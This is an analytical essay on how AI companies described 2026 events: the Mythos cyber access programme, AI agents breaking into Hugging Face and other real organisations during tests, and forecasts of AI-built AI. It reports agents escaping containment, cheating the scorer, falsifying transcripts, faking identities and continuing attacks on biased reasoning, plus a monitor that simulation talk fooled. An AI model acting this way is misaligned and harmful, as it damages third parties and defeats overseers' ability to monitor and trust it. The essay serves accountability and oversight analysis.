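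AISI recommended regular security updates, strong access controls, careful configuration and thorough logging. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic similarly recommended installing security updates sooner, turning on automatic updates, and starting to look for flaws using models already on sale. This advice is sensible even if Stenberg is right that Mythos finds few flaws that other tools would miss.

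It is hard to tell how much of the official response was due to Anthropic's announcement. The regulators wrote about frontier models in general, and by May they could draw on AISI's tests as well as the company's claims. Anthropic had also been talking to US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities. According to a SecurityWeek headline, an official said Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, so the government's response seems to have included using the model.

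Software makers mostly responded by looking for flaws in their code and fixing them. Besides the work on Firefox and curl, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models, including Mythos and OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Amazon Web Services said it had found further ways to strengthen code that it had already tested heavily. Both companies were describing a project they had joined, and neither reported how soon customers installed the fixes.

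### From invitation to application

At first, Anthropic decided whom to invite. Open-source developers could apply through a separate programme, but being offered access did not guarantee getting it quickly. Stenberg accepted an offer, signed a contract and waited for weeks, then received a report from someone else who had access to the model.

Anthropic meanwhile planned to give more people access by testing new filters on a less dangerous Opus model and letting security professionals apply for an exemption if the filters blocked their legitimate work. By late May it had introduced the exemption process, called the Cyber Verification Program. Cheng and colleagues wrote that the program let the company block suspicious requests more aggressively without cutting off defenders.

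On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which it described as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity tasks. On 6 October it expanded the verification programme to three levels of access. Security teams can apply for the level that suits their work, and every level gives access to Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Members of Project Glasswing move to a level called Specialized Access.

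In six months, Anthropic went from inviting about 50 organisations to accepting applications from any qualifying security professional. The safeguard now depends more on how well Anthropic checks applicants and whether it notices when an approved account is used to attack other people's systems. The wider access also helps defenders Anthropic would not have thought to invite. Whether six months was long enough depends on how many of the flaws software makers had fixed by October and how many customers had installed the fixes.

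## How companies described the AI agent incidents of 2026

AISI tested Mythos by telling it to attack a simulated network. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the agents to attack other targets.

A company explaining such an incident can make the model, the test, a contractor or itself the subject of the sentence, and each choice suggests a different fix. If "the model hacked" someone, the company should train it differently. If the test was misconfigured, engineers should isolate tests better. If a contractor made an error, the company should supervise contractors more closely. If the company responded late, there should be rules on who must report what, and how soon.

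### Five statements from three companies

In July, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test got onto the internet, which OpenAI had tried to prevent. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible, and on 26 August it published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

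On 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had each broken into a different organisation's systems. Anthropic's prompts had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected to the internet. In a longer assessment, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January.

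Meta confirmed on 5 August that its model Muse Spark had exploited a flaw in another company's service during a test, as Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*.

| Statement | Main grammatical subject | Motive given | Time to disclosure | Fix it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | "The models" | "Hyperfocused" on solving the test | 10 days after the break-in; 1 day after OpenAI traced it to its models | Training and containment |
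| Anthropic, 30 July | Claude for the attacks; a "misconfiguration" for the cause | Finishing an exercise it took to be simulated | About 3 months after the earliest incident; 6 days after discovery | Containment and clearer instructions |
| Meta, 5 August | "A misconfiguration by Irregular", then the model | None in the quoted remarks | Same day as a press report | Supervision of contractors |
| OpenAI, 26 August | The agents, but also "we" | Cheating on the test | Warning signs in late May; public account of them from 5 August | Training, monitoring and faster escalation |
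| Anthropic, 9 September | Claude | Finishing the task, even at the risk of real harm | About 8 months for the fourth incident | Training |

In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that it runs such tests without its usual filters. But it wrote that in this test safeguards "were intentionally not enabled", which leaves out who made the decision. It also called one of the models "pre-release", then explained a week later that the model was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. The correction matters because "pre-release" makes readers worry about a coming launch, when the model had caused damage without being released.

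Meta attributed the open connection to Irregular, a security laboratory that had tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI. Irregular had also built the tests in Anthropic's incidents, but Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Anthropic acknowledged that either side could have checked the connection beforehand or watched the logs, and said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* also links Irregular to a separate incident involving OpenAI. When several customers of one contractor have similar problems, improving supervision has to include checks by the customers themselves.

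How quickly a company disclosed an incident depends on whether the delay is counted from the incident or from its discovery. Anthropic published six days after it found its first three incidents, but the earliest of these dated from April, and the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. A reporting duty that begins at discovery gives a company little reason to look for incidents. Anthropic looked because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Its first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed the January incident. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Meta confirmed its incident after The Information reported it earlier the same day, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

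In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. OpenAI wrote that the significance of this was "not apparent" to the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more directly that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The two descriptions are compatible, but readers might conclude from OpenAI's that the signs were hard to interpret, whereas Axios' would lead them to ask who should have stopped the tests.

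### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", mainly because Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation. "Believed" is human-like wording, but here it made the model look less dangerous because it implied that Claude didn't know the systems were real.

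In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The company was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

To test this explanation, Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from various points in the run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed the targets were fake, it should have attacked less often when it had less reason to believe that. The researchers also showed single pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much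 more likely to treat them as signs of a real system.

Anthropic concluded that the model showed "recklessness" and "biased reasoning", the latter meaning that it interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In an August post, Anthropic had called this "motivated reasoning". "Biased" is more careful because it describes a pattern in the output without claiming that the model had a motive.

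The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented that incident, whereas Mythos 5 apparently also needed different training. An internal research model had stopped once it concluded that its target was real, and Anthropic had cited this in July as a reason for "cautious optimism". But when researchers reran the situation, the model usually continued the attack.

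Anthropic had also listed four differences between its incidents and OpenAI's. Two of them, that the fault was mainly operational and that the newest model had stopped, looked much weaker by September. A third still held, since Anthropic's models had used an open connection while OpenAI's had broken through a barrier. The fourth was that Anthropic had found its incidents in its own review, although OpenAI's disclosure had prompted that review.

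One of Anthropic's automated monitors was susceptible to the same error that appeared in the company's July post. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because references to a simulation in the reasoning made the attack look harmless. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

"Claude was reckless" also leaves out a decision Anthropic made during training. The company produced two versions of Mythos 5 and trained only one on impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It chose to release the other version, which its staff found much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now says that removing those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's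 unusually bad behaviour.

In a later simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had designed the simulation to provoke such actions, so these rates don't predict ordinary use. The models that caused harm also wrote that their surroundings were fake in some way, which was true this time because they were in a simulation.

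### What OpenAI's agents were after

OpenAI wrote in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. In August it again called looking up solutions online a "primary driver". *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reached a somewhat different conclusion, that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Two METR staff members and a scientist from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote the paper.

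About 1,200 agents that should have been working alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the answer to any task. But they had also read a paper about the test and expected the scoring program to check how they got their answers. So they looked for ways to make cheating appear legitimate, including material on Hugging Face that might help. OpenAI's scoring program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

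The two explanations overlap, since OpenAI also wrote in August that the agents' reasoning about the scoring program kept them attacking Hugging Face after they had the answers. But the difference in emphasis affects which fix looks sufficient. Testers can store the answers more securely if agents only want answers, but agents that want to fool the scoring program may also tamper with the records people use to check their work. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents they studied showed clear interest in altering their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately false records, although these were small, easily noticed trials. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring program.

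The investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, the kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic, but in this case the agents' behaviour supports what they wrote. The agents already had a way to produce the answers before they attacked Hugging Face, so a search for answers can't be the whole explanation, although some agents also looked for solutions to particular tasks.

OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. They spent six days at the company, mostly studying events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad terms of the arrangement. It also suggested changes of emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some of them. They took no payment and said they had noted any removals that were important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong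 copy objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation on "extremely restrictive terms", and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident.

OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded the company's safeguards and response. The investigation therefore provides good evidence about the agents but almost none about the managers. This scope in effect focused the report on the agents, which were also the grammatical subjects of OpenAI's own sentences.

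OpenAI published one finding that suggests the way it ran the test contributed to the attack. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI had agents work on them for a long time without giving them an acceptable way to stop.

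### The dispute over "rogue" and "escaped"

Reporters mostly described the incidents as things the models did. The Associated Press referred to OpenAI's "rogue models" in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), and CNN added Meta to a list of companies with "AI agents going rogue". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) opens by saying that the model got onto the internet "on its own", and reports two paragraphs later that Meta blamed a misconfiguration. Fortune headlined a story *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), although Anthropic had written that Claude never deliberately tried to escape.

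Outsiders can at least check whether a model "escaped", because escaping requires getting past a barrier. OpenAI's agents escaped in this sense. Anthropic's and Meta's models used connections that somebody had left open by mistake. According to IBM, Irregular told reporters that Meta's case involved no escape.

ComplexDiscovery warns against confusing escapes with behaviour outside the limits of a test, and cites a case AISI reported in August. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access, and recorded 19 actions it had not authorised. In the most serious episode, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence maintainers of real open-source software. AISI found no resulting harm. No model had escaped, so a stronger barrier would have helped only if it also blocked the access AISI meant to provide. A reader who judges danger by whether a model "broke out" would overlook this case.

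"Rogue" is vaguer. It suggests that a model disobeyed or had its own goal, but Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks. The word fits OpenAI's agents better. Some of them abandoned their own tasks to help the group, and one wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" before continuing. Others refused to join in. But a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which readers would not expect from the word "rogue".

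The main objection to such wording is that it hides what people decided. People who think of an incident as a machine's rebellion may not ask who approved the test. OpenAI ran the test without the monitoring it used elsewhere, and later found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic told its models something false about their internet access and didn't say which systems were off limits. Bri Kopecki of IBM said, "This is not evil AI", and blamed missing groundwork and rules.

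But wording that leaves the agents out also obscures their behavior. A misconfiguration explains how Claude got onto the internet, but not why it spent hours trying to publish a malicious package. OpenAI accurately described the July attack as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The blogger Willison (2026) calls the attack "accidental" in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI didn't intend it, but "accidental" poorly describes several days of coordinated work by hundreds of agents.

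One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task. This explanation still describes the system in terms of aims. It is more useful than "the software malfunctioned" because it lets readers predict that an agent with an impossible task may look for help in places its testers never considered.

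A description barely longer than a typical headline can cover what both the people and the agents did: "OpenAI ran a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and its agents broke into another company's systems to cheat on the test." Experiments on describing AI in human terms have had mixed results, so it is unclear how much the word "rogue" by itself changes how readers judge the risk.

### What the companies changed

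The companies' measures went beyond the fixes that their first statements suggested.

- OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.
- OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It also restricted access to the research model behind most of the attack.
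- OpenAI required monitoring of models' written reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found signs that Claude had reached the internet. It later resumed them, including those run by outside partners, under new rules.
- Anthropic paused riskier training exercises for several weeks. Some were still on hold at the end of August.
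- Meta said that it was investigating.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The move was part of a programme that began in April, before Anthropic knew of any of these incidents, so it doesn't count as a response to them.

In July, OpenAI focused on what its models did, but many of its measures concern containment and monitoring. Anthropic first emphasised an operational failure, but by the end of August it was also working on its models' behaviour. The wording of the first statements therefore doesn't seem to have limited what the companies' engineers did. It probably mattered more to outsiders, who had little other information for several weeks.

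OpenAI also addressed the slow response. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Companies need a separate deadline for notifying the owner of a system that an agent has entered, since the victims in Anthropic's incidents could not start repairs until Anthropic contacted them.

Under Anthropic's new rules, outside testers should write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If an engineer leaves a connection open, the second sentence becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated, while the first still applies. Testers must also confirm beforehand that a task can be solved, which would have removed one of the main causes of the Hugging Face attack.

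METR will investigate Anthropic's four incidents on broader terms than it had at OpenAI. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. These terms should make it easier to find out what Anthropic's staff knew and decided, as well as what Claude did.

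## Claims about AI that will build AI

Companies also make claims about models that nobody has built yet. These are harder to check than claims about the summer's incidents, where investigators could reconstruct what the agents did. The most important claim is that AI may soon develop better AI without people. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now use this forecast to argue for limits on the whole industry.

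Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system designs and trains a successor that is better at AI research, and that successor then builds a still better one. People would have less time to examine each model before it started work on the next. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* also raises the possibility that rare faults in today's models could compound from one generation to the next. Most of this development would happen inside the company, so tests timed for a public release could come too late.

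People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean quite different things. Anthropic wrote in June that "we are not there yet", referring to a system that develops its successor entirely on its own. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google, who said that month that the company was seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement. These statements are compatible if Amodei and Kilpatrick meant that models help to build their successors, but a reader who sees only "starting to happen" can't tell whether that is the intended meaning. OpenAI's September report on the subject used the abbreviation "RSI" and, as Willison noticed, never spelled it out. He called RSI "their new AGI", which seems fair, since both terms are loose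 enough for people to disagree about whether they describe something that already exists.

### A goal and a warning

According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) says the company has reached the first goal and is making "strong progress" towards the second. The company expects an automated researcher to make advanced AI cheaper and to work on safety as well as capabilities.

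Anthropic's June essay gives no target date. It calls full recursive self-improvement "not inevitable", unlike the OpenAI texts that treated AGI as certain to arrive. The essay describes three possible futures. In the first, which Anthropic considers unlikely, progress stalls. In the second, which Anthropic thinks its evidence points to, AI does most of the development work while people set the direction and judge the results. In the third, AI systems build their successors themselves, and Anthropic is least certain whether anyone could keep such systems aligned.

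Daily Sabah reported in June that Anthropic called full self-improvement plausible but uncertain, while OpenAI predicted it by March 2028. By September, OpenAI was describing a narrower aim, an AI researcher that "can work under human supervision", which is closer to Anthropic's second future than its third. OpenAI also said that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that the benefits of automated research did not necessarily make rapid self-improvement desirable.

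The companies therefore differ more in tone than in their plans. Both are handing more of their research to models and say they would slow down if the risk became unacceptable. OpenAI's date sounds more reckless than "plausible", but it is more useful for risk assessment because a regulator can work backwards from March 2028 to decide when safeguards have to be ready.

News reports made Anthropic's warning stronger. Fortune's headline was that the company "urges a global pause on development", and Nolan (2026) repeats this in the opening paragraph of *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Anthropic had written only that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development. Scientific American was closer with its summary that companies "should be ready to slow down". A reader of the Fortune headline would expect Anthropic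 to stop training models, but the company was proposing to help create a way to slow or pause development.

### What the research intern can do

OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction". Some of these tasks would take an experienced researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result.

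The most quoted measurement is that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. An agent that spends three hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in three hours, so the figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents but very little about how much research they replace. Spending figures have the same limitation. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

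OpenAI's figures on success are more informative. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Such intervention is consistent with the definition, which requires human direction. Those tasks are shorter than the few days the definition mentions, though, and OpenAI says the need for steering grows with complexity.

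The number of interventions doesn't measure how much time the agent saved. On a task that would take a person six hours, the agent saves nearly all of that time if a researcher spends ten minutes correcting it, but only two hours if the researcher spends four reading its work and redirecting it. Both cases count as a success with an intervention. The figure also leaves out time that people spent on tasks where the agent failed.

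OpenAI acknowledges several of these problems. It calls its measurements preliminary, notes that its researchers had more computing power as well as better agents, and reports that agents did very little high-level planning. "Intern" is a reasonable description of such a system's skill but a less helpful one of its scale, because a laboratory can't run thousands of human interns overnight.

### What Claude "leads"

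In its June essay, Anthropic reports some very large numbers, most of them with caveats. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which Anthropic says is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

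In one experiment that comes closer to research, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem about whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

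Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions at which a researcher had gone off course, showed the earlier work to Claude, and asked what it would do. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. That sounds as if the model has better judgement than the researchers, but Anthropic had picked moments when the humans chose badly. On 127 moments when the human's choice was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If researchers went wrong at one step in ten (an invented rate), and every step was one kind or the other, the model would do better at about 24% of steps:

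0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% = 24.4%

In September, Anthropic published a broader index of automation and reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic notes that its own models produced the ratings. A model might rate its own work generously or misjudge what counts as leading. Outside researchers could check for this by rating a sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings.

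Even if the ratings are right, "leads" is easy to misread. A manager who leads a quarter of a company's projects usually decides which of them are worth doing, but the June essay describes that kind of judgement as the area where people still have the advantage.

### Drastically faster, but less than twice as fast

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, refers to "drastically faster" progress. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, finds no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. A reader would think from the essay alone that AI was already starting to drive its own development, but might conclude from the card alone that little had changed.

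Both can be true, because a level of automation is different from a rate of progress. Anthropic itself cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which holds that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast as people did, the overall speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
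|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

If 26% of the work were automated and the rest took as long as before, research would go about a third faster at most. This isn't an estimate for Anthropic, since Claude also helps with much of the work that people lead. If Claude let people do the other 74% one and a half times as fast, and did its own share ten times as fast, research would go about 1.9 times as fast overall. Limited computing power may also hold research back, however quickly anyone writes code.

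"Drastically" has no number attached, but Anthropic's evidence suggests one. In June it wrote that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling every four months, compared with every seven months previously. That is 1.75 times the earlier pace, which is less than twofold, though many people would call it drastic. The figures don't show that AI caused the change, because companies were also spending far more on computing power and staff. The system card's conclusion concerns only sustained acceleration caused by AI.

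In September, the writer Ramez Naam took a more sceptical view in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, which interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing little or no improvement. OpenAI reports rising success on the tasks its researchers delegate to agents, but the researchers choose those tasks. As they learn what agents do well, they may delegate more of that work, so the success rate can rise even if the agents stay the same. Testing agents on a fixed set of tasks avoids that problem, though the set may leave out the kinds of work where agents have improved most.

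I think the system card is the better guide to how much AI was speeding up research in September, and the automation index is the better warning of what could follow. As the table shows, going from no automation to 50% makes research at most twice as fast, but going from 50% to 80% can take it from twice to five times as fast. A company that strengthens its safeguards only after confirming that research is twice as fast may therefore have little time before the speed doubles again. The index had risen by about 25 percentage points in six months. It may not keep rising at that pace, since the remaining work is probably harder to automate, but safeguards should depend on the share of work automated as well as on measured speed.

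### From forecasts to proposals for slowing down

These forecasts have shifted the companies' proposals from release decisions towards what happens inside a laboratory. On 6 September, the day OpenAI published its figures on research agents, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called *An Alien Mind*. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, also discusses the two publications together. A person who believes that AI is speeding up research has more reason to want a slowdown, so the two publications are less at odds than they appear.

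In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in AI companies, joint efforts by democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI, and coordination with China. Embedded evaluators are outsiders with employee-like access. They are particularly relevant to self-improvement because they could see how a company uses a model internally, months before its public release. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for its competitors and has since begun working with such evaluators. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

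On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The two principles that most directly affect the speed of development, as described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors and to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

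Amodei announced several voluntary measures at the same time. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period that exempts safety work. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

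Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. A wait would slow them more if the new model were much better. In September, Amodei had argued that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year. The estimate depends on the forecasting model's assumptions about how AI speeds up research, which are hard to check for the same reasons as the companies' claims.

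### Limits based on perplexity

Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, of 22 November, proposed a measure that companies could use to agree on a limit. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens, in which the model gave the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity is better. Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*, he considers this urgent because AI could help produce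 fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and progress might then outpace work on monitoring and safety.

OpenAI published years of its perplexity measurements with the essay, although they help competitors judge where it stands. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers perplexity to a limit on computing power because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. A company that found a training method twice as efficient could make a much better model without exceeding a computing limit, but the improvement should show up in the model's perplexity.

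Comparing companies is harder because their models divide text into tokens in different ways, and longer tokens are harder to predict. For example, if two models predict a passage equally well as a whole, one that divides it into 100 tokens might have a perplexity of 4, while one that divides it into 80 would have a perplexity of 5.7. Testers can correct for this by measuring prediction per character on the same text, but they also need text that no company has used in training. thezvi mentions that OpenAI had only a small amount of such text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of the measurement.

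A bigger problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining. OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason before answering. If governments had set a limit just beyond GPT-4's perplexity in 2023, it would have allowed almost everything OpenAI released until late 2025, and they would have had to rely mainly on the "other measurements".

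Perplexity has improved a great deal since GPT-5.3, so a limit on it might restrict companies more now. But nobody knows which dangerous abilities would appear at which score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted this for each capability. A threshold for cyberattacks at least concerns a particular harm, whereas a perplexity limit is useful mainly as a signal for companies to stop and run the more specific tests.

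The condition for crossing the limit is even vaguer. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone that would allow this, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Without an agreed test, each company could decide that its own monitoring was good enough.

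### Can one company slow down alone?

Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if its leading competitors did the same "in a verifiable manner". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one competitor will never agree. Daily Sabah reports that people widely consider the condition nearly impossible to meet soon.

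The June offer committed Anthropic to almost nothing. Anthropic said a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but its offer specified none of these. The company also acknowledged that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

As with the pause pledge that Anthropic dropped in February, the defence is that stopping alone would only change which company was ahead. The strength of this defence depends on what the companies want. If each would rather slow down together than race, and races only because it expects the others to, conditional offers and a reliable way to check them could be enough. But companies won't keep a promise to stop if each would rather keep going while the others stop. Anthropic describes the incentive to cheat quietly as "enormous", which suggests the second case. That is a good argument for legislation, which Amodei asked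 for in November.

The claim that no company can slow down alone has also become harder to defend, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both briefly done so. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer, and Anthropic has postponed its next model. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also concedes that Anthropic speeds up the field by being ahead. If so, slowing down should take some pressure off its competitors, and a pause by the leader would achieve more than another company taking the lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi makes the related criticism that Anthropic, by racing to set an example on safety, also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

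There is little sign so far of competitors easing off. Freedom Bunker counts four frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November.

A partial pause can also leave the total amount of research almost unchanged. When OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra in August, it analysed training runs and found that the computing power used for models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in a week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total dropped by only about 2%. The rules served their purpose, which was to make OpenAI's most dangerous model safer to work on. But an industry-wide limit that covered only the largest models could also leave total research almost unchanged.

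Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's delay either. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to begin. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from its 14-day rule. The company had mentioned the delay in its share prospectus in October, which makes the delay more believable. An embedded evaluator could check both the start of training and the exemptions, so embedding evaluators may be the most useful part of Amodei's plan, and Anthropic could adopt it without anybody else.

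A law would bind every American company, which would remove the fear of losing to a domestic rival but leave the fear of losing to a Chinese one. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait that applied only in the United States would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build such AI first.

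## Company statements under securities and consumer law

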